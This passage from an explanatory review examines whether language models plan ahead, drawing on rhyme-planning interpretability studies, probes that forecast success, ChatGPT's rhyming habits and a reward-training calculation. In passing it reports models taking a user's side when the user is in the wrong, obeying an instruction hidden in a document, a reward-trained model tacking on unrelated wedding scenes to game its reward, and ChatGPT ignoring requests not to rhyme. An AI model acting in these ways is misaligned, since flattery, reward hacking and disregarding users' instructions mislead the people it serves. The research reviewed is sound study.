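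### Why looking back need not mean planning

The two teams' measurements hardly conflict, even though Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal and Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models relied on the line break. Both teams could change the rhyme at the rhyme word in nearly all models. Both found that the line break mattered in Gemma3 27B and had little effect in the Qwen3 and Llama models. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in only one other model, Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

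| Study | Where it changed activations | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | Last word and the words before it | Both changed in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | Rhyme word or line break | Rhyme, and whether the middle led to it | Rhyme word worked in all 23 models; line break clearly in two sizes of Gemma |
| Ma and Rui | Rhyme word or line break | Rhyme only | Line break worked in one of 14 models |
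| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | Rhyme, and whether the middle suited it | Rhyme changed in larger models; middle fitted no better |
| Jacopin | Each token of the prompt | Next word only | Effect peaked just before the rhyming word |

The teams disagree about whether a change in the rhyme word is evidence of a plan. By itself, it isn't. Suppose a model does nothing about the rhyme until it reaches the last word, when it attends to "brick" and picks a word that sounds similar and suits the sentence. If researchers make the activations at "brick" resemble those of a word ending in "-ain", this model will write "rain". The intervention has much the same effect as editing the first line of the poem, and any model that can rhyme would respond to it. Attention gives the model access to earlier tokens at every step, so it doesn't have to store the rhyme anywhere else.

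An effect at the line break is more informative, because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have put any rhyme information there. But the model may only have copied the sound, before choosing any word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a single word, "light" or "night", they shifted its probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering towards a whole rhyme family worked better. Those models seem to carry forward mainly a sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "rabbit" at the line break, although it appears nowhere in the prompt.

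Ma and Rui's result also does not meet the full definition of planning, even for Gemma-3-27B, because they tested whether the line ended in the new rhyme but not whether the preceding words led up to that rhyme. The evidence for backward planning in this model comes from Maar and colleagues, who found that steering at the line break and steering at the rhyme word had similar effects on their planning measures.

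A model can also look back and plan at the same time. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. Their output mattered only at certain tokens, usually towards the end of the line. In four couplets, the researchers examined a token where steering changed the wording, such as the choice between "every trick" and "sun and rain". Giving the two heads the output they had under steering reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the effect. The rhyme therefore affects which phrase the model starts before it reaches the rhyming word. The model is planning a few words ahead, using information it retrieves as it writes.

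Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the strongest case for a plan that covers a whole line. Some Gemma models carry the rhyme forward to the line break, and their wording tends to lead towards it. Most of the other open models seem to reread the rhyme word and adjust mainly the end of the line. Maar and colleagues find stronger planning in larger models, as do Hanna and Ameisen. But size alone does not explain where planning happens, since the line break mattered in Gemma2 9B but not in a Llama model almost eight times as large.

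### Keeping a rhyme within reach

Planning a rhyme helps a model avoid an error. Once Claude 3.5 Haiku has written "His hunger was like a starving", it can finish with "rabbit", which both rhymes and makes sense. If it had begun "He pulled it up and ate it in the", it would likely have ended with a word such as "garden" or "kitchen", and the couplet would not have rhymed. By choosing "rabbit" first, the model avoids openings like this one. The benefit is the same as with "an accountant", but it extends over a whole line.

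Here too, the model can get this benefit without representing a failed rhyme. The features in these experiments represent a word to reach, a sound to match or the approach of the end of a line. Anticipatory avoidance would require a feature for "this line will not rhyme" and a change in wording caused by that feature, and none of the studies reports either.

The model switched from "rabbit" to "habit", a candidate that had been active from the start, because the researchers removed "rabbit". Nothing suggests that the model had judged "rabbit" likely to fail. The end-of-line features in Qwen-3 are a little closer to steering away from an expected error, because they make the model look up the rhyme in time. However, they indicate that a rhyme is due, not that the model is about to miss it.

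Jacopin directly tested whether a model corrects a choice forced on it. He injected one rhyming word into Gemma 2 2B, then a contradictory feature a few layers later, at up to twice the strength. The output did not change, and the first word became more likely. He tested only for correction within the computation of a single token, so a model might still correct itself over the course of a line.

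The "green" experiment comes closest to testing whether the model steers away from an error it expects to make, because "green" does not rhyme with any of the first lines that Lindsey and colleagues print. A model that checked its plan against the rhyme should sometimes have rejected the word. In most of the sampled poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku instead wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". After "There once was a bot named Claude", it continued "who tried to be helpful and green". The injection may have been strong enough to override any signal that the rhyme was wrong, so the result doesn't prove that the model has no such signal.

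## Signals of success or failure before the first word

The studies of articles and rhymes looked for a word that a model was going to write, and none reported a representation of an upcoming error. Other researchers have looked more directly for such a representation by recording a model's activations after it reads a question but before it writes anything, then testing whether those activations predict if the answer will be right. The activations often predict this with moderate accuracy. It is harder to tell what they represent, and there is little evidence that models use that information.

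### How to build a success probe

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built probes of this kind for mathematics and programming problems. A model that samples its tokens can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so they first measured how often it succeeds. They had the model attempt each problem K times and computed

success rate = correct answers / K

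A model that solves a problem in 35 of 50 attempts has a success rate of 0.7. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 attempts for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Five attempts give only a rough estimate. A model with a true success rate of 0.9 on a problem will solve it in all five attempts about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

A few formatting tokens mark the end of a user's question and the start of a chat model's reply. Next, the researchers recorded the activations at one of these tokens, in one layer, as a list of numbers **h**. They fitted a list of weights **w** so that the weighted sum **w** · **h** came as close as possible to the success rate. They tried many layers and tokens, kept the combination that worked best on a separate set of problems, and tested it once on new problems. To predict only whether an answer was right or wrong, they fitted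 a similar model that outputs a probability.

The right-or-wrong probes were scored by AUROC, the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the probe gives the right answer the higher score. Suppose a model answers five questions, three correctly, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrectly, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, the exception being 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all the scores would leave the AUROC unchanged because it measures only the ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be badly calibrated.

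### Hard for students and hard for the model

A problem that is hard for people can be easy for a model, and vice versa. To separate the two kinds of difficulty, Lugoloobi and colleagues used problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained one probe to predict these scores and another to predict a model's success rate, both from that model's activations on the same problems. They evaluated both probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if a probe puts the problems in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

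Probes of the models' activations predicted what students find hard better than they predicted what the model itself gets wrong. The probes for human difficulty reached 0.83 to 0.87, while those for the model's own success reached 0.64 in two Qwen2.5-Math models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probes for success reached 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high.

Some of this gap may come from the labels, since a score based on five attempts by a model is noisier than one based on results from many students. The wording of a problem also predicts much of its difficulty for people. A predictor based only on which words a problem contained reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, but only 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success.

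Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted whether the most common of GPT-OSS-20B's five answers to each problem would be right on other sets of mathematics problems. The last four columns give each predictor's AUROC.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
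| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The model solved more problems at higher effort, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones it would solve. This may be because success at high effort depends more on reasoning the model has yet to do. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that the signal remains in a more complicated form, since a non-linear probe recovered much of the lost predictive performance.

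Both explanations are tentative. The predictors that used only the text also got worse, so the failures that remain at high effort may be harder to predict from any input. There are also few such failures. The figures are averages over three sets of problems, one of which has only 30, and at high effort the model got only two of those wrong. A good part of the 0.64 may depend on where the probe ranked those two failures.

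The length of a model's reasoning might show whether it works harder on problems it expects to get wrong. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, and this link grew stronger at higher reasoning effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning length follows human difficulty more than the model's own chance of failing, so the model uses many tokens on problems it can easily solve. But they also found that the model wrote more on problems it was more likely to get wrong, as one would expect if length followed the model's own difficulty. Separating the two explanations would require comparing problems that the model solves equally often but that differ in how hard students find them.

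At every level of effort, the probe for the model's success predicted the model's failures on the competition problems better than the students' results did, so it contained information that human difficulty does not.

### From trivia to sums and word problems

A probe that works only on the kind of question it was trained on may have learned the quirks of those questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) therefore trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

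Their probe is simpler than the one above. They averaged a model's activations over the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. For comparison, they trained another predictor on the same trivia questions to predict which ones the tested model would get right. Its input was a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, rather than the tested model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

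| Questions | Example | Probe | Text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | The collective name of the four Hindu holy books | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | The country Hungerford is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | The country that won a gymnastics event in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
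| Word problems | Clips sold in April and May | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible version did so for all six. On new subjects the probe usually did better, with the largest advantage on simple sums. The probe had picked up something more general, whereas the text-only predictor had presumably learned which trivia topics a model is weak on, which doesn't help with arithmetic.

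The probe did little better than guessing on word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics exercises that take several steps. A probe trained on the word problems classified about two thirds of them correctly, so the activations do contain some information about success on these problems, but it lies in a different direction. The directions for the smaller sets of questions were mostly unrelated to one another, except for those for cities and birth years. Describing these directions as a single signal that the model will answer correctly is therefore misleading. Recalling a fact and reasoning through several steps can fail for different reasons, and the activations seem to reflect this.

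Some models occasionally replied that they didn't know, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions had the lowest scores, lower even than questions on which the model guessed wrong. This pattern would appear if a model declined to answer because it had a signal of likely failure, but also if an unfamiliar name separately caused both the low score and the reply. The probe had also partly learned to give these questions low scores, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained it.

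### Whole answers and long coding jobs

Probes can predict more about an answer than whether it is right. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the full response: its length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would introduce, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasons, whether that option would be right, and whether the model would judge a claim correctly. All six probes beat chance, even on a different set of prompts for the same task.

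Dong and colleagues call this planning. They define a model as planning its response if a probe can predict the response's properties better than chance. Hanna and Ameisen replied to this with their story-animal experiment, in which replacing the activations that a probe could read seldom changed the animal.

Several of the six properties could follow from the question alone, even if the model hasn't planned its response. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem needs a longer answer than a question about a capital city. The number of steps in a solution depends mostly on the problem. One of the multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". A model may well have settled on that option by the end of the question without having prepared the explanation it gives before its answer. Dong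 and colleagues leave open whether the representations they found influence the response.

They also applied two of their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They read this as the model starting with an outline, then focusing on local writing, then returning to the plan. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the model stores the same information differently while writing.

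The longest forecasts come from coding agents, models that read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded more than 22,000 runs by two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 programming tasks. After every edit, they checked whether the program passed its tests. They then trained probes on the activations at one step to predict whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later.

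For Laguna-XS.2, the probe's AUROC for the current program was about 0.77 on one set of tasks and 0.82 on the other. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later, and to 0.52 and 0.60 for the program 50 steps later, still slightly better than guessing. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents anticipate the outcome of edits up to roughly 25 steps before making them.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The program doesn't change between edits, so each step keeps the result of the last edit. Laguna's typical run had only two edits on one set of tasks and four on the other. In many cases, the program 25 steps later must have been unchanged, or another version that also failed. A probe that detected only whether the current code works would therefore seem to predict future results. So would a probe that detected whether the task is hard, which might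 explain why the AUROC levels off instead of falling to 0.5.

Silva and colleagues checked that probes trained on shuffled results score 0.5. This rules out a probe that memorises its examples, but it does not rule out either of these explanations. A stricter test would use only the steps after which an edit changes the result, and measure whether the probe predicts that change.

### When the outcome is still open

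A model's final answer is often not settled before the first word, though a probe that reads a single forecast at that point assumes it is. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measured how the likely final answer changes as a model writes. At each token of an answer, the method substitutes other tokens the model might have chosen and has the model finish the text many times from each. The resulting outcome distribution gives the probability of each final answer from that point. In GPT-3.5, a single token could move the model from low to high confidence in one answer.

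*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Llama-3.2 3B. In one question, a book sold for 27.50 at a profit of 10 percent, and the model had to find the percentage profit or loss if it had sold for 25.75. The model correctly worked out that the book cost 25.00, which makes the right answer a profit of 3 percent. Then it wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". The right answer was still likely until the word "loss", after which the model nearly always concluded that there was a loss of 3 percent.

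A model could avoid this kind of error by looking ahead, so it matters whether its activations contain the outcome distribution. Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the distribution at each token, using ten questions. The probe on Llama's activations reached a loss of 0.11, where loss measures how far the prediction was from the measured distribution. Always naming the most common answer gave a loss of 0.85.

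They then gave the same text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a probe on its activations to predict Llama's outcomes. If everything the probe needed were in the text, Gemma's activations should have worked about as well as Llama's. The probe on Gemma's activations had a loss of 0.19. Most of the information was therefore available in the text, but Llama's activations held a little more about its own outcomes. The comparison is a good one, but the result is small because the experiment used only ten questions and the test tokens came from the same answers as the training tokens.

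A model's behaviour can be just as uncertain before the first word. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviours such as refusing a request, taking the user's side in a quarrel and obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23 and 88 percent of the prompts led to different behaviour on different attempts. In one example, the model complied with a request 70 percent of the time if its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to", and 40 percent if it began "Alright, so I need to". A probe applied before the first word could not have told which of these rates would apply, because the model had not yet picked that word at random.

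### A forecast, or a description of the question

These results have a more modest explanation. Obscure names and long calculations cause models to fail, so a probe that detects either will predict failure even if nothing inside the model represents failure. The model would represent only features of the question, and the researchers, who know which answers were wrong, would have linked those features to failure.

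Wording alone cannot fully explain how well the probes predict outcomes. The text-only predictor did worse than the probe on most new subjects, and Gemma's activations predicted Llama's outcomes less well than Llama's own. But wording does explain a good deal. On trivia, predictions from wording alone matched or beat the probes'. For one small model in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, the number of words in a mathematics problem predicted failure better than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68). For another model, on programming problems, a predictor based only on which words were present did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

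A description that depends on the model is much harder to rule out. In the birth-year test, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its lowest-scoring questions was about a German royal named Victoria, and Mistral replied that it didn't know. The probe may have been detecting how familiar each name was to Mistral. Familiarity depends on what each model was trained on and retained, so another model's summary of the question would miss some of it. But a name can be familiar to a model without the model having drawn any conclusion about its coming answer. The highest-scoring mistakes also fit the familiarity explanation. One was the birth year of A. A. Milne, a famous author, which Mistral got wrong by ten years.

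If a probe predicts whether a model will succeed, its score should change when the model's chance of success changes, even if the question stays the same. GPT-OSS-20B can be used to test this because it can be told to reason at low or high effort on the same problem, and it solves more problems at high effort. A probe trained at low effort should give a higher score to a problem that the model can solve only at high effort as soon as the instruction changes from low to high. If the score stayed the same, it would reflect the problem itself and not the model's chance of solving it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a new probe for each effort level, which can't distinguish these two cases because each probe learns its own relation between activations and success.

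The same difference separated learned avoidance from anticipatory avoidance in the calculator example.

### Whether models use the signal

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested whether a model processes its answers differently when it is uncertain. They treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones and estimated the probability of the model's final token at each layer. Across five models and 11 sets of questions, that probability developed in much the same way for right and wrong answers, rising suddenly at similar layers. They also found some evidence that more capable models may handle uncertainty differently. A signal of uncertainty could affect which token a model picks without changing how the probability builds up, so the similarity between right and wrong answers is weak evidence that the models don't use such a signal.

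Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) ran a more informative test, an intervention, in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. They trained a probe to predict how difficult humans find a problem, then used its weights to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved 500 mathematics problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. Strong steering towards "hard" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. Because steering towards "easy" and "hard" had different effects, this was probably more than a general disturbance, and the probe's direction does influence what the model writes.

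When Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", it wrote more code, and its answers became shorter and more often correct. This influence does not look like avoidance. If a model used a signal of difficulty to guard against errors, making a problem seem harder should make the model more careful, so it might check its work or write a short program to do the calculation.

In the main example, the model without steering repeated one word until it reached the length limit. With steering towards "easy", it wrote some code and found the correct answer, 64. Much of the gain may therefore have come from preventing such loops, which a small model may be prone to on problems that resemble hard ones. The steering direction came from students' results, so the experiment did not test a signal of the model's own failure.

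Zur and colleagues steered Llama towards the right answer in the bookseller problem. They took the average difference between its activations in texts that ended with "3% profit" and in texts that ended with another answer, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. This worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never afterwards, so a warning would have had to act before that word to help. Across the tokens of this one answer, steering tended to work better where the right answer was more probable (a correlation of 0.57). However, the researchers supplied the right answer as the target, and a model trying to avoid an error has no such target. The experiment shows when the model's answer can be changed, but it doesn't test whether anything in the model would start that change.

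Software outside the model can use these signals. Lugoloobi and colleagues used success probes to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On one standard set of mathematics problems, this routing matched the 92 percent accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, at about 70 percent lower cost.

Kortukov and colleagues trained probes to predict which behaviour was more likely from the model's activations at the end of each sentence. The probes were 64 to 91 percent accurate. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse at this, so the signal was not just a record of behaviour already in the text. The researchers then had the model write several candidates for each next sentence and used a probe to choose among them. In quarrels where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B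 normally took the user's side about 70 percent of the time. This fell to 14 percent when the researchers always kept the sentence that the probe rated least likely to lead the model to take the user's side.

This comes close to anticipatory avoidance, because a forecast drawn from the model's own activations is used to redirect the output before the unwanted answer appears. But the selection happens outside the model and leaves its activations unchanged, so it does not test whether the model uses the forecast when it writes on its own. Kortukov and colleagues also steered the activations for comparison, using a direction taken from finished answers rather than from the forecast.

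## ChatGPT's rhyming poems and the effect of reward training

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it could write long rhyming poems with few false rhymes, which earlier models had rarely managed. Users soon noticed that nearly all the poems were the same kind, and that the model kept rhyming when they asked it to stop. Training may have taught it to write only the poems it could finish, which would mean that ChatGPT was avoiding its own weaknesses without anyone having intended it.

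### One kind of poem

The writer Gwern Branwen gave the fullest description of ChatGPT's poems in the comments under *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. "Mode collapse" means that a model keeps producing only a few of the many kinds of output it could produce. Branwen wrote that ChatGPT's poems came in four-line stanzas with end rhymes, very regular line lengths and often a vaguely positive ending, and that it was hard to get anything else, even with explicit instructions and examples.

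Branwen also quotes experiments from 2023 in which Sawicki and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for not rhyming. Even when the prompt contained 17 example poems, only about a quarter of the results departed from regular, rhymed verse.

ChatGPT seemed much less skilled when Branwen chose the problem. He asked it to explain a simple pun he had made up and got six different explanations, all wrong. Another commenter objected that ChatGPT had done fairly well at finding rhymes for unusual words. Branwen replied that this test let the model choose its answer, so it could use a rhyme it had memorised. A harder test would give it two words and ask whether they rhyme, or use words that nobody had written before.

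One reason to expect this weakness is that a model receives each token as a unit, without its letters or sound. It has to learn from people's writing that "light" rhymes with "kite", and it could memorise many such pairs without learning how rhyme works in general.

### More planning, or safer rhymes

Branwen suspected that ChatGPT planned its rhymes more than the original GPT-3 did. He argued that its couplets were too good for a model that ended one line on any plausible word and only looked for a rhyme at the end of the next. But he also thought it had become limited to rhymes it had memorised. A model doesn't need to be good at difficult rhymes if it never writes a line that requires one. Both explanations could be true, since a model could plan carefully and still use only easy rhymes.

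Another commenter doubted that the amount of planning had changed. The model may always have looked ahead and found a few coherent ways to continue. In pretraining, it could make their first words only slightly more likely, because most texts continue differently. Later training would have rewarded those continuations reliably, so the model learned to concentrate on them. Suppose the original model foresees a line that will rhyme and gives its first word a probability of 0.2. If training raises this to 0.9, the poems will rhyme far more often, even though the model looks no further ahead than before.

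Branwen replied that it would be hard to distinguish these explanations by looking only at a model's output. The original GPT-3 often broke off a poem to add a comment or start another one, and a model that stopped doing this would appear to rhyme better. Giving the trained model a half-written line would not distinguish them either, because training had only prepared it to continue lines it would have started itself, and it might do badly on other lines for that reason alone. He suggested using the question as a test case for research on models' inner workings.

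Researchers could test this by taking the interventions since used on couplets and applying them to a model before and after reward training. If the planned word became active earlier after training, the model would be planning further ahead. If it became active at the same point but had a stronger effect on the text, training would have increased the influence of the same planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that later training did not improve Qwen-3's use of "an", which is mild evidence against the idea that such training generally adds planning.

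### Perhaps raters just liked rhyme

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The chatbot then gets a reward for outputs that the reward model scores highly.

In Branwen's account of ChatGPT's poems, raters probably favoured rhyme because anyone can see whether a poem rhymes, while judging free verse takes more effort and more interest in poetry. The reward model also takes tokens as input, so it would recognise only familiar rhymes. Training the chatbot to score well on the reward model would push it towards those rhymes, whatever the user had asked for.

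Reward training explains the missing free verse better than avoidance of expected errors does. Free verse has no rhyme to get wrong, so a model steering away from failed rhymes should have written more of it. ChatGPT also constantly rhymed when told not to, which is itself an error. Avoidance could explain why the model kept to a narrow range of rhymes, but a reward for familiar rhymes would have the same result. Reward training doesn't distinguish a failed poem from one that raters disliked, because both get a low score.

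The other habits that janus describes also suggest that training can narrow a model's output when there is no error to avoid. When asked "are bugs real?", an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 would write that there is no one answer, often giving more than 99 percent of the probability to a single next token. When janus rewrote part of the reply, the model usually returned to the same ending. A noncommittal reply to an odd question may be the safe choice, but the model also strongly favoured 97 when janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, and 97 is no safer than any other number in that range.

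It's also unclear how much of this is due to RLHF. The post originally attributed text-davinci-002's habits to RLHF, but janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, according to Arthur Conmy's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). Conmy found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF. In some cases, RLHF models spread their probability over more tokens than models without it. Branwen objected that measuring one token at a time can miss the problem, since a model may have many ways to word a story and still end every story the same way.

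Branwen's example was a model that Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, had described to janus. While Christiano was at OpenAI, he and his colleagues trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, after which all its stories ended at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there smoothly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Janus predicted that it would do this more often when the opening offered no short, plausible way to reach a wedding. That pattern would look much like abandoning a plot because it cannot reach a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

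Later models varied in their tendency to rhyme. Branwen first found that he could easily get GPT-4 to stop rhyming, then withdrew this claim and became much more critical of its poetry. His overview *Generative AI mode collapse* describes models that refuse to write unrhymed poems or gradually steer them towards rhyme. It also describes how ChatGPT's habits spread to other companies' models because developers trained them on its output. We can't infer a model's own weaknesses from a habit it copied this way.

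Claude 2 and Claude 3 seemed less affected. In the thread, Branwen suggested that this was because Anthropic trained them with feedback from a model applying written principles, none of which favours rhyme. If he is right, this supports the explanation based on raters' tastes, because Claude also processes text as tokens and would have had the same trouble with sound. But these are one writer's impressions of models that companies have since replaced, and the models differed in many other ways.

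### Why imitation doesn't teach a model its limits

The debate about the poems has not settled whether ChatGPT was avoiding anything. There is a stronger theoretical case that reward training could produce avoidance and that imitation alone would not reliably produce it.

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a forum post that predates ChatGPT, Leo Gao explains how imitating experts can make a model overconfident. Behaviour cloning trains a model to give a high probability to whatever an expert did, and pretraining does much the same with a vast amount of text. But an expert's choices depend on what the expert knows. Someone who knows a subject well rarely stops to ask a question, so a model that copies such people will rarely ask either, even if it knows much less. It then has to guess the missing facts and continue as confidently as the expert would, and the failure is hard to notice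 because nothing in the text marks the guess.

A model that knows more than the expert has the opposite problem and gathers facts it doesn't need. The mismatch can also arise when the model and the expert have the same facts. Gao imagines an agent that can do a sum in its head or accept a small penalty to use a calculator. If the agent learns by imitating people, it will use the calculator too rarely if it is worse than them at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better. Cheng and colleagues later measured both kinds of mismatch in real models.

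Christiano's *Against mimicry* has a more extreme example. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds, but the pile collapses 5 percent of the time. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. But if the robot's aim is to do what the person does as often as possible, it should fail every time, because failing matches the person in 5 percent of trials and stacking slowly never does.

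Rhyming verse poses a similar problem. Poets begin lines that need a difficult rhyme because they can finish them. A model that imitates poets will begin such lines about as often, but may then have no good word for the end. It would do better to choose an easier rhyme, but imitation doesn't teach it this, because the poets didn't need to.

Christiano thinks the sensible response is to fall back on maximising some measure of success, though he worries about the problems this causes. Gao argues that reward pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that is too confident or too cautious gets less reward.

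### How reward does

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a multiplication problem in two ways. It starts writing digits (mental arithmetic) 60 percent of the time, and then gets the answer right 30 percent of the time. It calls a calculator the other 40 percent of the time, and then gets the answer right 90 percent of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is

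0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54

The advantage of an opening is the average reward that follows it minus this overall average. It is 0.3 − 0.54 = −0.24 for mental arithmetic and 0.9 − 0.54 = +0.36 for the calculator.

To choose between the openings, the model computes a score for each, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of opening *i*, its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Raising zᵢ slightly makes pᵢ grow at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), while the probability of each other opening *j* shrinks at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Let rᵢ be the success rate after opening *i*, and J the average reward. Adding up the effects of these changes on the average reward gives the policy gradient, the direction in which the logits should move to raise J fastest:

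∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

This is the probability of the opening multiplied by its advantage.

| Opening | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.24 | −0.144 |
| Calculator | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.144 |

If one step of training adds these gradients to the logits, the probability of mental arithmetic falls from 60 to 53 percent and the average reward rises from 0.54 to 0.58. Further steps continue in the same direction. In real training, the success rates aren't known in advance, so the gradient is estimated from the model's attempts at many problems. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

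The 0.3 reflects the model's later errors because it averages over everything the model might write after its first digit, including every dropped carry and misplaced zero. Training makes the first digit less likely because those errors tend to follow it. The model never has to represent the errors, since the grader marks the answers wrong and the gradient changes the weights. After training, the model can call the calculator simply because it sees a multiplication problem, which is learned avoidance.

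The habit still depends on the model's own ability. If mental arithmetic worked 95 percent of the time, the average reward would be 0.93 and the gradients would be +0.012 for mental arithmetic and −0.012 for the calculator, so training would slightly favour mental arithmetic.

The gradient for imitation doesn't include the model's own success rate. If the people in the training text choose opening *i* with frequency qᵢ and the model chooses it with frequency pᵢ, the gradient for imitating them is qᵢ − pᵢ. If they use mental arithmetic 60 percent of the time, the gradient is zero for a model that also uses it 60 percent of the time, whether the model then gets 30 or 95 percent of the answers right.

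A method between plain imitation and reward training may help explain text-davinci-002. Suppose a developer has the model attempt many problems, keeps only the right answers and trains the model to imitate those. Out of 100 attempts, 18 will be right by mental arithmetic and 36 by calculator. A model that imitates these 54 examples will use the calculator 67 percent of the time instead of 40. Keeping only right answers thus makes what the model imitates depend on how often it succeeds with each method. If the highly rated samples that OpenAI used came partly from its own models, training on them could have narrowed text-davinci-002's output in this way without any RLHF.

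Reward training doesn't always teach a model its limits well, because the model learns slowly about openings it rarely tries. With two openings, the size of the gradient is the product of their probabilities times the gap in their success rates. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a gap of 0.6 give a gradient of 0.144. If the model called the calculator only 1 percent of the time, the gradient would be about 0.006, and the model would be very slow to learn to call it more often. Similarly, a chatbot that hardly ever writes free verse gets few chances to learn that some people like it.

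Developers also often penalize the model for moving away from the original model. Gao points out that the standard penalty (the KL penalty) discourages a correction to the model's confidence as much as any other change. In the calculator example, a KL penalty with a weight of 1 would stop training when the calculator's share reached 55 percent, while a weight of 0.1 would let the share pass 99 percent. But a weak penalty leaves the model freer to exploit flaws in the reward, as the model that wrote about weddings did.

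### When a habit becomes a forecast

Learned avoidance could turn into anticipatory avoidance if a signal of likely failure is already present in the activations, as probes suggest it sometimes is. Suppose the 30 percent success rate hides two groups of problems that look alike. The model can always solve 30 percent of them in its head and can never solve the other 70 percent. If it always uses the calculator, it earns an average reward of 0.90. If it uses the calculator only when mental arithmetic would fail, it earns

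0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93

The model can get the extra 0.03 only if its choice depends on something that differs between the two groups, such as an internal signal of success.

Training can make that connection by itself. Let the signal *s* be +1 when mental arithmetic would fail and −1 when it would succeed, and let *w* be the weight that connects the signal to the calculator's logit. If both openings start with the same probabilities as before, the gradient on *w* is

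0.6 × 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.158

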